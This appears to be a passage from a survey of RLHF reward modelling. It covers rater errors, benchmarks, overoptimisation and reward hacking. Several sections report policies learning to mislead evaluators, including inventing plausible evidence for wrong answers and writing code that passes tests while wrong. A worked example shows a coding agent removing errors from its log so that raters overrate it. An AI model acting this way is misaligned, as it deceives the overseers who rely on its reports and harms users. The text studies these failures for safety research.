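The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound either cautious or authoritative, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when a response sounded assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. A reward model trained on these judgements would learn to penalise caution even where it made the response more accurate.

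Assertiveness correlated with overall marks at 0.68, though better responses may sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar marks. This is only preliminary evidence about how RLHF affects the policy, because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many other ways.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

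Developers could manage these biases more easily if they could see when a policy was exploiting them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make errors harder to spot. One policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They could consult the passage or run their own tests on the code.

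The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering policy, one with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they imitated how their evaluators checked code by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
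|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained policies' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the specialised reward model, their judgements were less accurate than a coin toss. They still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. The question-answering policy had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

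A policy trained directly on correctness misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible. But a later replication attempt casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no means of checking whether it did, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

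Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the failure, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they repeated the experiment with a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training instead of staying near 50. When they put the old faults back but kept the newer language model, accuracy barely improved, but it also did not fall as the reward rose. The original failure may therefore have depended partly on the older language model. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

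*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. The second point is partly persuasive, but their own evaluators could at least consult the passage. The human results still show that training can make errors more convincing when the reward is assigned without access to the truth, but they are weak evidence that this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

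### Raters who see only part of what happened

Judging with incomplete information is a common problem, and a reward model without the passage is an extreme case. A person who judges an AI agent's work, for example, may see a summary or a log but not every file the agent changed. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues studied what RLHF teaches a policy when raters have to rely on their own beliefs about what they can't see.

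Let J be a policy's true average value and J′ the average value raters would give it from what they see. If O is the average amount by which they overestimate it and U the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

J′ = J + O − U.

RLHF maximises J′, so if the resulting policy has a lower true value than the best available one, it must have a larger O or a smaller U than that policy. A larger O means that the policy makes its results look better than they are. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive behaviour, whether or not it involves anything like intention. A smaller U means that the policy gives up some true value to show how well it did, which they call overjustifying.

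Suppose a coding agent installs a program and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A working installation is worth 10 to the user, a known failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user goes on to rely on the broken program. Raters see only the log. When it contains no errors, they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the program works and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so they value the result at 8.5. The agent could also write a long record that proves whether the program works, but having to read it lowers the value to the user by 0.5.

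| What the agent does | True average value | Raters' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors in the log | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Removes errors from the log | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Writes the long record | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Training on the raters' judgements favours the agent that hides its errors, which is the worst of the three for the user. If the developer prevents this, training favours the long record, although an ordinary honest log would be better. The raters are not careless or irrational, and their beliefs about clean logs may even have been accurate before training rewarded the agent for removing errors from its logs.

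Lang and colleagues also report proof-of-concept experiments in which accounting for what raters can see improved the results. In the example, a developer who knew that raters saw only the log could treat their approval as evidence about logs rather than about installations. But the developer would also need to know what the raters believed about the things they did not see.

Full information would not solve the problem if the system can change what people want. A person might value serious news at 6 and celebrity gossip at 4, but come to value gossip at 9 after a few weeks of reading little else. A recommendation system that supplies only gossip does badly by the original values but very well by the later ones. If the developer keeps collecting comparisons, the reward model will score the change as an improvement, even though the person judges their own preferences correctly at both times.

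*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as something the system's actions can change. It compares eight ways of deciding which values should count, such as those the person has at the start or those they have at each moment. Each one either encouraged the system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful. Better raters cannot solve this problem, because someone must still decide which of a person's changing values the system should serve.

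### How far help for raters goes

Most of the other errors come from a lack of time, knowledge or information, so the natural remedy is to give raters more of these. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for this purpose. A developer first trains assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants then help people judge the next agent's work, and that agent can in turn help people judge a harder task. For example, someone judging a long novel might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check whether the characters develop consistently. The method requires each assistant's task to be easier than the task it helps people judge, and the assistants must not share the errors they are supposed to catch.

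Experiments have mostly tested a single step of this process. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people a language model's critiques of summaries, and they found about 50 per cent more flaws than people without the critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63 per cent of the time. The model sometimes reported faults that did not exist, but contractors working with it did so less often than the model alone.

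In another approach, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. People who could not read the passage answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims up to 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI.

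These gains are in people's judgements, and do not show that a policy trained on those judgements would be better. The replication by Chandna and colleagues comes closer to showing this, since access to the full passages accounted for most of the rise to 72 per cent accuracy, but the passages were given to models and no human raters were involved. *RLHS* (2025) proposes another kind of help, simulating the consequences of a response before collecting feedback on it. A shopper, for instance, would judge a recommendation after seeing how the purchase turned out.

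More time and expertise should help raters catch errors that a careful reader can find. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments came from people who had no time limit, and in the assertiveness study, researchers caught errors that crowdworkers missed. But both are expensive, and neither helps when raters can't see the evidence they need. Aggregating more crowdworkers' votes is cheaper, but it works only when most of them are right.

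The results support a narrower version of the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues accepted that judging a choice between two answers might be as hard as making it, but expected an explanation to make judging easier. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, every answer came with an explanation, and after training the explanations made wrong answers harder to reject. The debates improved people's judgement on the same kind of question. The studies differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that an explanation is most useful when someone else has both the evidence and a reason to challenge it.

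## How accurately do reward models judge new responses?

A reward model's accuracy usually means how often it gives the better of two new responses the higher score. Nvidia measured this when it tested its HelpSteer2-Preference models on Ai2's *RewardBench*. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

When people supply the labels, their disagreements limit a reward model's accuracy. Suppose one rater labels each pair of responses and any two raters agree 73 per cent of the time, about the rate in OpenAI's early language experiments. If every pair splits raters 84 to 16, agreement is 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, and a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match 84 per cent of the labels. But if raters are unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they still agree 73 per cent of the time, and even the best possible reward model will match only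 73 per cent of the labels on average. The maximum accuracy is therefore between 73 and 84 per cent. The InstructGPT reward models were not far below this, matching 69.6 per cent of the choices made by raters whose labels they had not been trained on.

Much more capable models do no better at predicting human votes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro and the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. The models matched only 63 to 69 per cent of votes from Chatbot Arena, but were right on 92 to 93 per cent of pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2, where the worse response usually has a definite fault. Disagreement among voters probably explains much of the difference, although the models may also judge by different criteria from the public.

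### RewardBench 2

One way to avoid the ceiling is to use only pairs with a clear right answer. The original *RewardBench* did this by using responses with faults such as code bugs and incorrect facts, but reward models soon scored close to the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists one that scored 95.0. It also notes that the developers of another reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. A reward model trained on the test's prompts can score well without judging new responses well.

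*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets a point only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table shows the best reward model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and a general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

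| Domain | Prompts | What the good response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact rule | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as it should | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
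| Ties | 102 | Gives one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The precise instructions domain includes rules such as "Answer without the letter u". Both models scored lowest in this domain, although a few lines of code can check such a rule perfectly. Developers who care about exact instructions would do better to check compliance with code than to wait for better reward models.

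The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer. It should also put a wider gap between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another, so that training does not push the policy towards always saying "red".

Some of the labels used to measure accuracy are themselves uncertain. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate. For safety, Malik and colleagues left out the most disputed categories and checked every example by hand, but the right answer can still depend on policy. In one example, the response labelled good refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, though some people would want the explanation.

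Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model must now rate the good response above three bad ones instead of one. A model that rates the good response above any single bad one 90 per cent of the time would rate it above all three only 73 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, because all three involve the same good response, so the format probably lowers scores by somewhat less than this. By the same calculation, a score of 66.3 per cent on precise instructions corresponds to about 87 per cent on pairs.

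The score of 84.1 was still near the top a year later. *Skill-RM*, published in June 2026, lists it above the scores of a system that judges by written rubrics (82.3) and two reward models that reason before giving a verdict (71.0 and 70.1). The 92 to 93 per cent that Lai and colleagues report for general-purpose models can't be compared directly with 84.1, because they split each prompt into three pairs and left out the Ties domain. If the pairs were independent, 93 per cent accuracy on pairs would mean about 80 per cent on the four-way test.

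### Judging style instead of substance

RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether reward models can ignore style. The correct response is more detailed or more elaborately formatted in its easy pairs, while the wrong response is in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for many reward models, including these four.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
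| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model did worse than random guessing on the hard pairs, so style influenced its scores more than correctness did. The last model scored only about 4 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. Reward models can evidently learn not to let style outweigh correctness, but many widely available ones have not.

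The training data make such shortcuts likely, because a comparison records which response won but not why. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate of two responses, and in 900 of 1,000 pairs it is also the longer one. A reward model that measures only length will be right 90 per cent of the time, both on these pairs and on any test with the same mix. The other 100 pairs are the only evidence that length is not what matters, and length may be much easier for a network to detect than a factual error. If all 1,000 winners were longer, the labels could not show whether raters preferred accuracy or length, and more data of the same kind would not help. The developer would need pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter, or a record of the raters' reasons.

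In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to find the comparisons that encourage shortcuts and give them less influence. They made edited copies of each winning response, using simple rules to remove formatting, cut repetition or tone down confident phrases. During training, they measured how much these edits changed the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. If the edits change the gap by 0.4 on average without reversing the ranking, the comparison gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Reversals reduce the weight further, to a minimum of 0.1.

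Liu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, their method raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for the one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed. Even with these gains, the smaller model did no better than guessing on the hard pairs, and the overall gains on RewardBench 2 were just 2.6 and 0.1 points. The method also has to update the weights as the model learns. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5 per cent, apparently because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to counter.

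### Searching for words that reverse the verdict

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers searched for small changes of wording that would reverse a reward model's correct verdict. They used 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Before any wording was changed, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with the human label on only 61.9 per cent of these pairs.

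For each pair that the reward model judged correctly, the researchers found the five tokens in each response that most affected that response's score. GPT-4o rewrote the text at those points, with instructions to keep the meaning, and the process was repeated until the verdict changed, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed 41.0 per cent of the correct verdicts. In a cruder test, the researchers added a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response and a warning to the better one. Trying up to five such pairs of sentences on each comparison reversed 36.0 per cent of the correct verdicts.

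These are worst-case rates, because the researchers kept trying until a rewrite worked or they ran out of attempts. An ordinary paraphrase would presumably do less damage. Some rewrites also changed more than the wording. One changed a tactful reply to someone who enjoys getting drunk so that it opened with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a rater might reasonably like less. But the worst case still matters, because reinforcement learning also searches for text that scores highly.

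The researchers then tried to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They used these features to learn a correction to add to each score. The correction restored 81.3 per cent of the verdicts reversed by the added sentences, but only 20.5 per cent of those reversed by paraphrasing. It also made about 4 to 6 per cent of the correct verdicts on unaltered text wrong. When the researchers added new sentences with a different vocabulary, the correction restored 68.7 per cent of the reversed verdicts, so it did not rely only on a list of phrases. Paraphrasing was harder to correct for, perhaps because it leaves no single suspicious phrase to detect.

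### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high RewardBench 2 score means a reward model will be useful. For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. They marked the selected responses on seven standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' average marks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

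The benchmark uses a fairly weak policy because stronger policies got so many of the 16 responses right that it mattered less which one a reward model picked. It may therefore be a poorer guide for a developer whose policy is already strong.

For reinforcement learning, the same policy was trained with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table shows five of the 17.

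| Reward model's starting point | Comparisons it learned from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

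The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 responses, but it barely improved the policy. One that scored 23 points lower improved the policy by 6 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same model. The relationship has to be close. Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. It also helped if the reward model's training comparisons covered prompts like those used in reinforcement learning, which the Skywork data did not.

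Nine reward models met both conditions and had normal labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. RewardBench 2 could identify very bad reward models, but among decent ones a higher score did not clearly lead to a better policy. Other accuracy benchmarks would have been no better, because their scores for the same 17 reward models correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model itself. The evidence on lineage is fairly narrow, since only three of the 17 reward models came from outside the Tulu family and all three started from the same Llama model.

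### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly, and they trace the problem to low reward variance. Reward variance is the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's average score, over the responses the policy tends to write. An accurate model can have low variance because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

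In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. One update by a policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO, changes the logit by

step size × probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

If every likely response scores close to the average, the logits hardly change. The table shows the effect of one update on a policy that gives each of three responses a third of the time, so its true average value is 0.5. The update uses a step size of 1 and no KL penalty.

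| | True value | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of response A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Score of response B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score of response C | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.17 |
| Policy's true average after one update | | 0.501 | 0.530 |

The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 27 times as much in this update, even though it ranks A above B. Without a KL penalty, both models would eventually lead the policy to C, but with a penalty, the accurate model might not move it far in that direction. If β is 0.1, the best policy for the accurate model's scores gives C only about 1.2 times as often as A.

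Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but putting all reward models on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments, does not always solve it. A reward model may use most of its range to separate good responses from gibberish that the policy never writes, and give nearly equal scores to all of the policy's actual responses.

In one experiment, researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They built a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order, so its scores had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and put only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses in the right order. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward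 more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The comparison included a reward model built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy does harm. A measure that averaged the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. High variance alone was not enough in a second experiment, which used public reward models. Training against the model with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much.

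These results help explain the RewardBench 2 findings. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, which ignores the gaps between scores. The gaps that matter in reinforcement learning depend on the policy as well as the reward model, so no benchmark that tests reward models in isolation can measure them. In the second experiment, different policies did best with different reward models. The Tulu policy may also have learned so little from the Llama-based reward models because their scores varied little across its responses, though this is only one possible explanation.

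### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The Alibaba study of written critiques found that generative reward models often reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues linked this fault to failed training by comparing Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a specialised reward model that reasons before giving its verdict. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions.

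The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average on eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its performance on such tests collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

To find the cause, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the two models gave. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and then check whether the reward model's explanation made the same essential points.

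| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly scores a sympathetic reply above a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. This counts as a success on a benchmark, yet during training the policy can raise its score by adding bullet points to any reply.

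The explanation is plausible, but two training runs cannot establish it, because the reward models also differ in size and training. Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. It also had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 1.7 per cent on RewardBench 2, when Lai and colleagues tested it as a reward model. As in the Alibaba study, a sound explanation that differed from the reference could count as wrong.

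Their attempted fix provides better evidence. They trained new generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding some for the right verdict alone and others only when their reasons also matched the reference. Rewarding the verdict alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but raised its rate of wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. Requiring good reasons as well cut the rate to 29.2 per cent. The policy trained with the stricter reward model averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only model. For the smaller reward models, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6.

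Lai and colleagues also report that accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a policy turned out, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 across the three benchmarks. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter measure, the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons. Much of that difference comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, their HelpSteer3 figures for the other six reward models give a correlation of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Six is a small number, but on these figures accuracy predicts the outcome fairly well unless a reward model has learned a shortcut that the policy can exploit. Checking the reasons was useful mainly because it identified the one reward model that led to a collapse.

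## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model?

A mistake that affects one response in a hundred barely changes a reward model's accuracy, but a policy that searches for high scores can find that mistake repeatedly. The search usually improves responses at first. Later, it may lead to what researchers call overoptimisation, where the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) keeps rising while the gold reward (the standard the proxy stands in for) levels off or falls.

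### Why high scores select for errors

A response can get a high score by being good or by being overrated, so picking the highest score favours both. Suppose each score is the response's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will then score about 2.5 above the average, and half of that lead will be error. With 256 responses the lead is about 4.0, still half of it error.

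In this case the scores exaggerate the improvement, but the responses keep getting better. They get worse only if the errors cluster among the highest scores. Suppose 79 per cent of a policy's responses are ordinary, with a true value of 0 and a score of 0. Another 20 per cent are good, with a value of 1 and a score of 1. The last 1 per cent have a flaw that the reward model scores as a strength, so their value is −1 but their score is 2. This reward model would look accurate on a benchmark, because it correctly ranks 94 per cent of pairs that contain two different kinds of response. The table shows what happens under best-of-n.

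| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The true value peaks at about 11 draws. With 256 draws, best-of-n picks a flawed response 92 per cent of the time, but a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

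The KL divergences come from the standard formula for best-of-n. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula assumes that no two responses tie, which is nearly true of long texts. The divergence grows slowly, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting policy even with 256 draws, though in the example that is still far enough to do harm.

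### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiments needed an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers replaced human raters with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

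The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α represents the early improvement and β the strength of the overoptimisation that counteracts it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

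According to these curves, a policy can lose everything it has gained. The gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The two scales are not comparable, however, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

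Larger reward models were more robust. Under reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy gained less, since it started out better, but it did not overoptimise more. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that their curves might break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

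They explained the shape of the curves with the two kinds of error in the examples above. Independent noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but cannot make it fall. They attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for instance, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy.

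### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They treat each response's gold reward as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

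average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. A policy that must stay close to its starting point can shift only so much probability towards the best responses, however good the reward model is. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels.

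The data-limited gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies it by only about 1.4. The increase is somewhat larger if few responses are relevant to each prompt. With p at 1 per cent, the bound rises by a factor of 1.8. Developers can also use the formula as a rough guide to how far to optimise, since a KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

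To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also reweighted the responses by their scores to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation.

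For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M. Across all proxies and both methods, the proposed formula explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent with clean labels and 94.7 to 96.3 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than its square root.

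These results are strong evidence that returns on extra comparisons diminish quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because each fit used only ten reward models and the two logarithmic curves are hard to tell apart over this range. But statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels. The results are also a best case, because the researchers used the gold model to find the peak. A developer without one would have to decide when to stop without knowing where the peak is.

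### The gold standard is also a model

These experiments treat the gold model's ratings as the truth. But if human raters tend to prefer confident falsehoods, a gold model trained on their comparisons will rate them higher too, and the experiment will count a policy that produces more of them as a success. Gold-model experiments therefore measure the gap between judgements and scores (j − s) but not the gap between what people want and how they judge (w − j).

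Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work and gave the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Some later experiments add random mistakes to the labels, but human raters' mistakes often favour particular kinds of response. Harm to users could therefore begin before the gold reward peaks.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may share some of its gold model's errors. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, but left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work. The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues provide some evidence from human raters, who also disliked the results of excessive optimisation. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs when people judge the results, though the exact curves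 might be artefacts of using gold models.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy that raises it can lower the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

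The first proxy is safe because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Language models choose their responses partly at random, which makes the condition for safety much harder to meet, because ranking every response correctly is no longer enough. For example, three responses might have true values of 0, 1 and 2 but scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best response 45 per cent of the time and the worst 55 per cent of the time has an average score of 1.35 and an average true value of 0.9. It outscores a policy that always gives the middle response, which has a score and a true value of 1, even though its responses are worse on average.

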